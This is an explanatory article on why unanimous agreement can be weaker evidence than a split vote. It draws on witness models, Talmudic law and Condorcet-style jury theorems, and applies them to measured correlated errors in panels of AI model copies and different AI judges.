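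In this example, a vote of 9–1 is much better evidence than 10–0, because nobody would have dissented if there had been a fault. The dissent would not help if the police had told that witness to disagree, since the witness would then have disagreed whether or not there was a fault.

It is still better to question more witnesses. Following the majority of four witnesses (and tossing a coin after a tie) identifies the right culprit in 96.7 per cent of all cases, compared with 99.5 per cent for the majority of fifty. A unanimous verdict deserves less confidence with fifty witnesses because fifty honest witnesses hardly ever all agree, so most unanimous verdicts come from faulty cases.

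Gunn and colleagues apply the argument to identity parades, in which police show each witness a suspect among several other people. They take their error rates from an experiment with a staged crime. In that experiment, 52 per cent of witnesses picked the right person when the culprit was present. When the culprit was absent, 80 per cent still picked somebody, or about 13 per cent for each of the six people in the line. Gunn and colleagues then suppose that 1 per cent of parades are biased, for instance because the suspect stands out or an officer drops hints, and that in a biased parade each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not.

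If half of all suspects are guilty, confidence in a suspect's guilt peaks at about 94 per cent with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 59 per cent with ten. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues suspect that real parades go wrong more than 1 per cent of the time. But they assume that a parade is either entirely fair or heavily biased, and that any bias affects every witness. In practice, police may run a parade properly for some witnesses and badly for others.

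### A court that acquitted the unanimously condemned

Gunn and colleagues cite a historical precedent, a rule in the Talmud, a central text of Jewish law. If all the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient court that tried capital crimes, voted to convict, the defendant went free. The court normally had 23 judges for such cases, and a conviction needed between 13 and 22 votes. Gunn and colleagues model the judges with error rates estimated for modern juries, and assume that in a biased trial each judge votes to convict 95 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of trials are biased and half of all defendants are guilty, a vote of 20–3 makes guilt about 99 per cent likely, 22–1 about 79 per cent and 23–0 only about 59 per cent. They warn that these figures are unlikely to be exact, because the judges discussed the case and so did not vote independently.

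The Talmud itself gives a different reason. In the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the court had to wait overnight before convicting, in case a judge thought of a reason to acquit. If all the judges favoured conviction, nobody would argue for the defendant, so the wait could not serve its purpose. *The Unanimous Verdict According to the Talmud* (Glatt, 2013) describes how later scholars disagreed about the rule. In the nineteenth century, Zvi Hirsch Chajes took a unanimous conviction as a sign of collusion, which comes close to the idea of a hidden fault. But the medieval scholar Meir Abulafia read the key verb as "sent away" and concluded that the court should execute the defendant at once, because unanimity left no doubt.

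The medieval jurist Maimonides included the rule in his code of law, with slightly different wording. Feldman explains in *The Many Lessons of Justice Scalia's Favorite Gemara* that some commentators infer from this wording that the rule covers only judges who were all convinced before the discussion began. On this reading, a unanimous verdict after a real debate would stand. A statistician would usually put more weight on the first votes, but the commentators were concerned that judges who all start out convinced will never look for the defence. The rule shows that suspicion of unanimity is very old, but it is weak support for the probability argument, since those who made it gave a reason unrelated to probability.

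### How people read misleading agreement

In *Too Good to be True* (2020), the economists Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas set out the plan for an online experiment to test whether people notice when agreement is suspiciously strong. Participants guess whether a hidden state is red or blue, and each participant who decides alone sees three signals. Normally each signal has a 60 per cent chance of showing the true colour. In one state, say red, there is also a 50 per cent chance that all three signals show the wrong colour. The instructions explain this rule, and both states are equally likely.

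Three blue signals are therefore a warning that the state is probably red. They occur 21.6 per cent of the time when the state is blue and 53.2 per cent when it is red, which makes red 71 per cent likely. Two blue signals and one red make blue 75 per cent likely, because the misleading process never produces a mixed result. Someone who treats the signals as independent, an error that economists call correlation neglect, would choose blue after three blue signals and be right 29 per cent of the time.

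The finished article, *Too Good to Be True* (*Management Science*, 2026), reports that participants performed poorly overall and that groups were about as accurate as individuals. Each group had three members, who each saw one signal and could report it to the others before voting. Members with differing interests tended to report their signals more honestly when the signals could mislead than when the signals were independent.

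A doctor who sees "8 out of 8" on a screen has less information than these participants, because nobody has told the doctor how often all eight copies share a mistake. But the experiment made misleading agreement far more common than a 1 per cent fault would. Treating signals as independent hurt the participants' results a lot, but someone who treated four of the witnesses above as independent would still be right 99 per cent of the time when they agreed.

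### When the paradox applies

The paradox depends on voters making honest mistakes at a known rate. If the witnesses above were right 99.9 per cent of the time instead of 90, fifty of them would agree in 95 per cent of cases when there was no fault. Their unanimous verdict would then be right about 99.5 per cent of the time, rather than 67. When a question is so easy that all honest voters would get it right, more agreement is no reason for suspicion.

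A developer rarely knows how easy a particular question is, and this weakens the paradox considerably. Suppose 20 per cent of questions are so easy that every voter gets them right, 1 per cent involve the fault, and on the remaining 79 per cent each voter is right 90 per cent of the time. Four unanimous votes are then right with a probability of 99.3 per cent, and fifty with a probability of 97.7 per cent, so confidence still falls, but only slightly. Hardly any of the ordinary questions produce fifty matching votes, so nearly all the unanimous ones are either easy or faulty, and the easy ones are 20 times as common. Confidence in a large unanimous panel therefore depends mostly on how common easy questions are compared with shared faults, which cannot be determined by counting more votes on the same question.

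Confidence falls only if a common fault is also possible; otherwise it keeps rising. How far it falls depends on the fault. In an AI panel, a software error might copy the first instance's answer to all the others. The shared answer would then be right as often as a single instance is, 90 per cent of the time, and confidence would eventually fall to that level. If the fault is a misconception from the training data, the shared answer is always wrong. With a 1 per cent chance of such a misconception, and no especially easy questions, fifty unanimous votes would be right only 34 per cent of the time.

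Faults can be milder than this. Gunn and colleagues discuss how contamination can distort a laboratory test of a Roman pot's origin. If a contaminated pot's results still depend a little on where it came from, confidence falls at first but then recovers and approaches certainty as results accumulate. They also note that if biases range from slight to severe, the outcome depends heavily on how common each degree of bias is.

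Most AI panels are too small for the fall in confidence to matter much. With the original figures for the witnesses, confidence drops only from 99.2 per cent at four votes to 98.9 per cent at eight. The difference from independent voters is much larger. Eight independent voters, each 90 per cent accurate, would be wrong in about one unanimous vote in 43 million. A 1 per cent chance of a common fault raises that to about one in 87.

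## Shared bias and correlated votes

Copies of a model with the same prompt and settings vote independently on any single question. Across many questions, though, they tend to be wrong on the same ones, because they all have the same chance of being right on a given question and that chance varies from question to question.

A bag of loaded coins, most favouring heads and a few favouring tails, behaves in the same way. If someone draws one coin and keeps tossing it, the tosses show more and more clearly which side it favours, but not whether that is the side the person hoped for.

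### A model with a favourite answer

Take a model that answers yes-or-no questions. On 90 per cent of them, each copy is right with probability 0.95. On the other 10 per cent, perhaps because the training data contain a common misconception, each copy is wrong with probability 0.95. A single copy is therefore right

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 86\%$$

of the time. Now suppose nine copies all agree. On both kinds of question, all nine give the model's favourite answer with probability $0.95^9$, or about 63 per cent, and they almost never all give the other one. Unanimity is equally common on both kinds, so it doesn't help the developer work out which kind this question is. The unanimous answer is right 90 per cent of the time, simply because the favourite answer is right on 90 per cent of questions.

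A unanimous answer from nine copies is wrong once in ten cases. A developer who knew only their average accuracy of 86 per cent, and treated the copies as independent across the whole test, would expect it to be wrong about once in 12 million.

| Copies, all agreeing | How often they all agree | Chance that the answer is right | Chance if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
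| 2 | 91% | 89.8% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 86% | 90.0% | 99.6% |
| 9 | 63% | 90.0% | 99.99999% |

The second and third copies help a little because they catch random slips, in which a copy doesn't give the model's usual answer. Further copies add almost nothing. Majority votes have the same limit. A majority of three copies is right 89.4 per cent of the time, a majority of nine is right 90.0 per cent of the time, and no number of copies does better. Confidence fell for the witnesses with a possible common fault, but here it levels off because these copies are as likely to agree when they are wrong as when they are right.

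The copies' errors are strongly correlated. One copy is wrong on 14 per cent of questions, but when it is wrong, a second copy is also wrong 66 per cent of the time. All nine copies are wrong together on about one question in 16, whereas nine independent voters with the same average accuracy would all be wrong on one in 48 million. Sasahara and colleagues also found that voters in simulated panels with correlated errors were all wrong together more often than independent voters would be.

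### What has to be independent

Votes can be correlated even when voters don't influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that a secret ballot makes votes independent. Secrecy stops one vote from affecting another, but it doesn't remove common causes, such as evidence everyone has seen, concepts and methods everyone has learned, or a hot and noisy room.

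Language-model agents also have common causes of error. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, list shared training text, biases from alignment (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) and cues in the prompt that pull every agent towards one answer. They call it "confabulation consensus" when several agents repeat the same faulty reasoning, which makes an answer's popularity an unreliable guide to whether it is right.

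Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give the example of a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. Even if the advisers don't talk to one another, they all read the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same mistaken theory. If one adviser is wrong, the others probably are too.

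The advisers are independent once all these common causes are held fixed. Someone who knows what the figures showed and which theory the advisers used can't better predict whether one adviser is wrong by learning that another was. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Condorcet's theorem, in its usual modern form, assumes that votes are independent when only the right answer is held fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that it should hold the whole problem fixed, meaning the right answer and every common cause of the votes.

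Copies of a model with the same prompt meet this condition better than human experts do, since only the random sampling differs between them.

However, holding more facts fixed makes it harder to satisfy Condorcet's other condition, that each voter is right more often than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes this as a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence. In the example above, each copy is right 86 per cent of the time across all questions, but the copies' votes are not independent. Their votes are independent once the question is fixed, but on one question in ten each copy is right only 5 per cent of the time. Neither way of describing the copies meets both conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

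Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a theorem that does apply. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a voter is right on a particular problem. Their theorem allows $\theta$ to fall below 1/2 on some problems. It requires only that, for any margin, $\theta$ exceeds 1/2 by that margin at least as often as it falls short of 1/2 by the same margin. Under this condition larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability approaches

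$$P\left(\theta > \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\left(\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

instead of certainty. In a very large group the majority is right on every problem with $\theta$ above 1/2, wrong on every problem with $\theta$ below it, and right half the time on those in between. For the copies in the example, the limit is 90 per cent.

If the condition fails, a larger group can be worse than a single voter. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, half of all problems are easy, with $\theta = 0.99$, and half are slightly misleading, with $\theta = 0.49$. One voter is right 74 per cent of the time. A majority of 1,001 voters is right about 63 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 51 per cent, because as the group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on the misleading problems. A model's average test score therefore doesn't show whether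 voting will improve its answers. That depends on how many questions have $\theta$ below 1/2.

### Jurors who share the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, study one common cause in detail. Jurors observe only the evidence of a crime, which depends on what happened but can mislead. For instance, the wind may have blown an innocent person's hair to the scene. Suppose an outsider knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. The outsider will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the outsider would have learned nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

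The jurors in this model vote independently once the evidence is fixed. Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer who doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence in the best possible way, and they assume that each juror is more likely than not to vote as this observer would. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal observer. The chance that the majority is right therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and adding more jurors can't raise it above that limit.

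The same limit applies to a unanimous verdict. Let $r$ be the chance that the defendant is guilty before anyone votes, $g$ the chance that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and $h$ the chance that it points to guilt if the defendant is innocent. As a unanimous jury grows, the probability of guilt approaches

$$\frac{rg}{rg + (1-r)h}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, $g = 0.9$ and $h = 0.1$, this is 90 per cent. A court that convicts only when guilt is more than 95 per cent likely can therefore never convict based on the votes alone. Dietrich and List note that even ten million unanimous jurors would not be enough in such a case.

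They also show that in a very large jury, a unanimous vote need not justify more confidence than a split one. If each juror has an 80 per cent chance of matching the ideal observer, an 80 per cent vote for guilt leads to the same confidence as a unanimous one. Either result leaves no real doubt about how an ideal observer would interpret the evidence, so any remaining doubt is about the evidence itself.

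Eight copies that advise on a drug after reading the same out-of-date article are in this position. But copies can also do worse than their evidence allows. Dietrich and List assume that jurors tend to interpret any body of evidence well, whereas copies of a model may all misread a good article in the same way. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to work out the answer, so the evidence doesn't mislead, but the copies can still share a mistake. A better article would raise the limit set by the evidence, but it would not help copies that misread whatever they are given.

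### Correlation that a large group can overcome

Correlated votes don't always prevent a large group from being almost certainly right. In 1989 the statistician Philip Boland, with Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong, studied groups with an opinion leader. Each of the other voters copies the leader with probability $f$, and otherwise votes independently. The leader and the independent voters are all right with probability $p$. When the leader is wrong, another voter is right only by not copying and then getting the answer right, which has probability $(1-f)p$. A large group can still outvote a mistaken leader if this is more than 1/2, or in other words if

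$$f < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

For voters who are right 70 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 29 per cent. Below it, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, even though the votes are correlated. Above it, a very large group is right only when its leader is, which is 70 per cent of the time.

In 1992, Krishna Ladha described dependence through the correlations between pairs of voters and showed that Condorcet's conclusion still holds if the average correlation is small enough. Dietrich and List observe that in earlier models of this kind, dependence usually makes the probability of a correct majority approach certainty more slowly as voters are added, but doesn't stop it from getting there in the limit.

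Copies of a model can behave like a group with an opinion leader even if they never communicate, because they share a favourite answer. The copies in the 90 per cent example vote exactly as they would if each followed that answer nine times out of ten and tossed a coin the rest of the time. If the favourite answer is wrong, adding more copies won't correct the majority, because the random votes can't outweigh the votes that follow it.

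### The effective number of votes

A single figure can summarise how much correlation reduces the value of extra votes. Write $X_i = 1$ if voter $i$ is right and $X_i = 0$ if not. Each of $N$ voters is right with probability $p$, so each $X_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, each pair has covariance $\rho\,p(1-p)$. The share of right votes is the average of the $X_i$, and its variance adds up $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances:

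$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i\right) = \frac{N p(1-p) + N(N-1)\rho\,p(1-p)}{N^2} = \frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}{N}.$$

For independent voters $\rho = 0$, and the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. For correlated voters it never falls below $\rho\,p(1-p)$.

A panel of $n$ independent voters would have variance $p(1-p)/n$. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

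$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

This is the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as the real panel's. As $N$ grows, it approaches a ceiling of $1/\rho$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | 3 voters | 9 voters | 100 voters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

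Even a small correlation matters in a large panel. At $\rho = 0.1$, a hundred voters are worth fewer than ten.

For copies of one model, the correlation comes entirely from the variation in $\theta$. Since the copies are independent on each question, the covariance between two of them across the whole test is the variance of $\theta$, so

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

In the 90 per cent example, the correlation between votes is $0.0729 / 0.1204$, or about 0.61. Nine copies therefore count as about 1.5 independent votes, and adding more copies never raises this above about 1.65.

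Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the formula to panels of AI judges built on different models. Using questions with known answers, Kohli records which ones each judge gets wrong, calculates the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges, and puts the average correlation into the formula.

Some of this correlation arises because certain questions are hard for everyone. To separate this effect from other dependence, Kohli sorts the questions into three groups by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them. A simulation then draws each judge's votes independently, using that judge's error rates within each group. If the real panel is less accurate than the simulated one, the difference measures dependence that shared difficulty does not explain.

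This test is sensible, but it defines difficulty by human disagreement. A question that people find easy may mislead every model, and Kohli's method would count the resulting errors as dependence beyond difficulty. With copies of one model, a developer could instead group the questions by $\theta$, the copies' own chance of being right. All the correlation within each group would then disappear, although the shared mistakes would be just as common. Whether shared mistakes are attributed to difficulty or to shared bias therefore depends partly on whether one measures difficulty for people or for the models.

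### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but it doesn't determine how often the whole panel is wrong together. The table compares the model from the 90 per cent example (A) with a second model (B). B's copies are always right on 79 per cent of questions, and on the other 21 per cent each copy is right with probability 0.34.

| | Model A | Model B |
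|---|---|---|
| One copy is right | 86% | 86% |
| Correlation between copies | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Effective number of votes among nine copies | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Majority of nine is right | 90% | 82% |
| All nine are wrong | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 90% | 99.4% |

The first three rows are the same for both models, but B's copies are unanimously wrong only about a twelfth as often as A's. When B is wrong, its copies usually split. A is as consistent in its mistakes as in its correct answers. But B is the worse model for majority voting, because its copies lean towards the wrong answer on more than twice as many questions. A developer who entered 1.5 votes in the formula for unanimous independent voters would get about 94 per cent for both models, which is too high for A and too low for B.

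The formula treats all pairs of judges as equally correlated, but in a panel of different models, some pairs may be much more closely related than others. As a check, Kohli also divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. This eigenvalue grows as the judges' errors become more correlated, and the method doesn't require all pairs to be alike.

Agreement between the two methods supports the averaging, but it doesn't determine the rate of unanimous error. Two panels of four reviewers, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, can show this. In the first panel, the reviewers form two independent pairs, and the members of each pair always vote the same way. In the second, a single reviewer's opinion decides all four votes a third of the time, and otherwise the four vote independently. The average correlation is 1/3 in both panels, and both methods give two effective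 votes for each. But all four reviewers are wrong on 1 per cent of questions in the first panel and 3.3 per cent in the second.

The effective number also doesn't account for which wrong answer each voter gives. Voters who are all wrong must agree if there are only two options, but with many possible answers they may disagree, which at least warns the user.

### A model with a shared wrong answer

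Ning Liu's model in *LLMs as a Jury* accounts for this with three inputs: the average accuracy $a$, the correlation $\rho$ between errors, and the probability $s$ that a voter who is wrong gives the particular wrong answer that attracts the others. With probability $1-s$, that voter makes a mistake that nobody else makes.

Liu looked at questions on which four models from different developers all gave the same wrong answer. One asked how many revolutions a particle makes in an accelerator. All four models set up the calculation the same way and got 2,500, but the correct answer was 3,536. In a chemistry question, all four gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. The chemistry answers show a shared convention more than a shared error, because the two figures describe the same quantity.

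The derivation begins by drawing a value of $\theta$ for each question from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are $a\kappa$ and $(1-a)\kappa$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

This distribution has mean $a$ and variance $a(1-a)/(\kappa+1)$. Since $\kappa + 1 = 1/\rho$, the variance equals $\rho\,a(1-a)$, which gives correlation $\rho$ by the formula for copies above. Given $\theta$, each of $N$ voters is right with probability $\theta$, independently of the others.

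The probability that all $N$ are wrong is the average of $(1-\theta)^N$ over all questions. For a beta distribution this average is a product:

$$E\left[(1-\theta)^N\right] = \prod_{j=0}^{N-1} \frac{(1-a)\kappa + j}{\kappa + j}.$$

The first factor equals $1-a$, the chance that the first voter is wrong. Each later factor is the chance that the next voter is wrong, given that the previous $j$ all were. The factors rise because each mistake makes it more likely that the question is hard.

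For the panel to be unanimous as well as wrong, all $N$ voters must also give the shared wrong answer, which has probability $s^N$. Liu calls the result the shared-error floor:

$$\text{Floor} = s^N \prod_{j=0}^{N-1} \frac{(1-a)\kappa + j}{\kappa + j}.$$

No rule based on agreement can detect these errors. Requiring more agreement before the system accepts an answer doesn't help, because these panels already agree completely.

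If $a = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, then $\kappa = 1$. For four voters, the product is $0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.733 \times 0.8$, or about 7 per cent, compared with 0.16 per cent for independent voters. The floor then depends heavily on $s$. The table also shows the share of unanimous answers that are wrong, found by comparing the floor with $E[\theta^N]$, the chance that all the voters are right.

| Chance $s$ of the shared wrong answer | 4 voters: floor | 4 voters: unanimous answers that are wrong | 8 voters: floor | 8 voters: unanimous answers that are wrong |
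|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 9.9% | 4.1% | 6.8% |

The same assumptions determine how often the most common answer is right. If $C$ voters are right, the other $N-C$ are wrong, and some number $A$ of them give the shared wrong answer. The right answer wins if at least one voter gives it and $A$ is no larger than $C$, so

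$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \sum_{c=1}^{N} P(C=c)\; P(A \le c \mid C=c).$$

Given $C=c$, $A$ follows a binomial distribution with $N-c$ trials and probability $s$. The right answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the mistakes are scattered. The formula slightly overstates how often the right answer wins, because it counts every tie as a win.

Some questions have several tempting wrong answers, especially in multiple-choice tests, where a wrong answer must be one of a few options. For these questions, Liu replaces $s^N$ with $\sum_j s_j^N$, where $s_j$ is the chance that a mistaken voter gives wrong answer $j$. All these inputs have to come from questions with known answers, but Liu finds that a few hundred questions are enough for useful estimates.

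Liu designed the model for panels of different AI models, but it assumes that every voter has the same $\theta$ on a given question, which is true of copies with the same prompt and only roughly true of models that differ in skill. For copies, the weaker assumption is that $\theta$ follows a beta distribution.

With that shape, the floor keeps falling as voters join, even when $s = 1$. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong falls too, reaching about 1.6 per cent with 100 voters in the last row of the table, whereas in the 90 per cent example it stays at 10 per cent however many copies vote. The difference arises because very large panels are unanimous mainly on questions where $\theta$ is extremely close to 0 or 1. When $a$ is above 1/2, a beta distribution puts more questions near 1 than near 0, so unanimity gradually becomes more trustworthy. A real model may have a cluster of misconceptions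 that it repeats almost every time, and a beta curve chosen to match only the average accuracy and the correlation can miss that cluster.

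## How often unanimous AI panels are wrong

Researchers have measured how often real panels are unanimously wrong by asking them questions with known answers and checking those on which every vote matched. Between 0 and 79 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the models and the questions. The earlier example of a model whose unanimous answers were wrong one time in ten was invented.

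### Eight copies of a small model

Wang and colleagues ran their medical system mainly on Qwen3-8B, an open model that is small by current standards, with eight billion parameters. In the first round, all eight copies received only the question and its answer options, so their votes could differ only because of random sampling. The researchers used four sets of medical questions, one of which, MedXpertQA, is written at expert level. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

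| Question set | First vote unanimous | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Share of all questions unanimously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro (medicine) | 59% | 17.7% | 10% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% | 12% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% | 23% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. The MedXpertQA result is more troubling because the system did little better than guessing, yet its copies agreed on more than a quarter of the questions. Eight independent random guesses among five options would all match about once in 78,000 questions. A model can strongly favour one option even when it can't reliably answer the question, so its copies may still agree.

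Answers were still more likely to be right when the first vote was unanimous than when it was split. When the copies needed four rounds to agree on a MedQA question, 58.2 per cent of their final answers were wrong.

The rate also depends on how a model was trained. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which is the same size as Qwen3-8B but specialised in medical reasoning, was wrong on 6.2 per cent of its unanimous MedQA answers, less than half Qwen3-8B's rate. The study tested only models of this size on multiple-choice questions, so the figures may not carry over to the larger models that most people use.

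### Copies of stronger models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports results for GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. For a much smaller model, the figure was 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than any other model, but its agreement was the weakest guide to whether it was right, with a correlation of 0.20 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Across twelve combinations of model and question set, the correlation was always positive and never above 0.6. The error rate for fully unanimous answers may have been lower, since an 80 per cent majority is a looser standard.

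Unanimous answers look far more reliable when newer models answer easier questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports how leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed on the American law school admission test. Five samples from the same model all agreed on 89 to 95 per cent of 1,037 practice questions. The models made few mistakes, so nearly all their unanimous answers were right. But when a model got a question wrong, it typically chose the same wrong answer all five times. Taking the majority of five samples corrected GPT-5's first answer on only 18 questions and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

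As a model improves, its unanimous answers become safer, but agreement may become less useful for finding the mistakes that remain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an earlier finding, based on fifteen samples per question, that errors repeated in every sample were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. It also cites a result by Bahuguna (2026) for two models on GPQA. On 57 per cent of the questions for one model and 66 per cent for the other, Condorcet's theorem worked in reverse, and majority voting was less likely to give the correct answer than a single sample was.

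Developers sometimes vary the prompt to see whether a shaky answer changes. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested one variation, putting each question to a model eight times with the answer options in a different order each time. Among the general-purpose language models, 17.8 to 21.5 per cent of the answers that stayed the same in all eight orderings were wrong. For the Jev models, the study's main subject, the figure was 36.7 to 37.9 per cent. Shuffling the options can expose an answer that depends on its place in the list, but it doesn't affect errors about the subject itself.

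*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* tested whether a model's preference for certain answers is enough to explain why its repeated votes agree on wrong ones. It tested five open models on two question sets, using 32 votes per question, and compared the results with a simple simulation in which each question has fixed answer probabilities and each vote is drawn independently. The simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers. Copies of a model therefore behave much like independent draws from the same probabilities, although the result doesn't show whether the training data or something else makes a wrong answer likely.

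*LLMs as a Jury* measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of two samples from the same model, across five sets of mathematics and science questions. By the formula for effective votes, any number of such copies is worth at most about one and a half independent voters.

### Panels of different models

Using different models lowers the correlation only modestly. In the same measurements, it was 0.52 for models of different sizes from one family and 0.47 for models from different developers. Using models from different developers therefore raises the ceiling from 1.5 votes to about 2.1.

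The largest survey of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, where every question had three wrong options, they matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. On the larger one, where most questions had nine wrong options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

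Random choice is a weak baseline because examiners write some wrong options to be tempting. People who get a question wrong would also pick the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. The survey shows that models' errors aren't random, but not that models make the same errors more often than people do.

Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. Even after accounting for this, more accurate models shared more errors than less accurate ones. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of that, because two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error when the key is wrong. This happens more often with accurate models.

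Kohli studied nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

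The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, but Kohli's simulation of independent judges predicted about 94 per cent. Difficulty, measured by disagreement among the annotators, explained only 7 per cent of the gap. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8 per cent of the time, so the other eight added only 0.2 percentage points. On two further sets of questions, the panel was equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes, and the best judge beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than judges from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

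On the same three data sets, Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, roughly twice as many as the AI judges. This comparison favours people in two ways. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool for each question instead of following the same ten annotators throughout, which removes the effect of any habits a person carries across questions. More importantly, the annotators' majority defines the right answer, so a misconception that most of them share counts as correct, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong.

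Hossain and colleagues had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made up of five small open models that each voted twice, under two different prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so their ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Changing the prompt had no consistent effect on error correlation. On one data set, a model's errors under the two prompts were less correlated than the errors of two different models, but on another they were more correlated.

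The researchers also tested three of the strongest models available, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models were right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 comparisons, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes counted as only 1.41 independent ones. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong 64 per cent of the time, nearly eight times as often as if their errors had been independent.

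The small models were still the worse panel. On the same 400 comparisons, the majority of the three strong models was right 93.3 per cent of the time and the majority of the ten small models 60.3 per cent, counting ties as wrong. Weak judges can have a high effective number of votes simply because many of their mistakes are haphazard.

Some of the correlation between strong models arises because the same comparisons are hard for all of them, but how much depends on which models are used to measure difficulty. When Hossain and colleagues sorted the comparisons by how hard the small models found them, the average correlation between six strong models stayed at 0.47, but it fell to 0.28 when they sorted by how hard the other strong models found them.

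### AI reviewers and human committees

Reviewing a scientific paper is closer to the open-ended work that many developers want from AI panels. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a December 2026 study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight reviews missed 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. As a group, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

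Wei and colleagues also asked nine AI models to decide whether each paper should be accepted. All nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2 per cent of papers when they read AI-written reviews, and on 5.8 per cent when they read the human reviews.

Some of that difference is unsurprising, since the conferences based their decisions on the same human reviews. Conferences can also make bad decisions, and problems that only the models noticed did not count in their favour in the main tally of missed weaknesses. The study therefore measures how far the AI panel departs from human judgement rather than how often it is wrong. Even so, the nine models voted unanimously against the committee about twice as often when they relied on reviews written by other AI systems, which is a reason to check what a panel has read before giving weight to its votes.

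### The evidence in favour of unanimity

Kohli's data also show that unanimity is informative. The nine judges agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were right on 90.9 per cent of them. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1 per cent of the time. Unanimous answers were wrong far more often than the 0.02 per cent expected from independent judges, but only a quarter as often as the other answers. These figures imply that the judges gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51 pairs that all nine got wrong. On the other 22 they split between the two wrong answers, so a user would have seen some disagreement.

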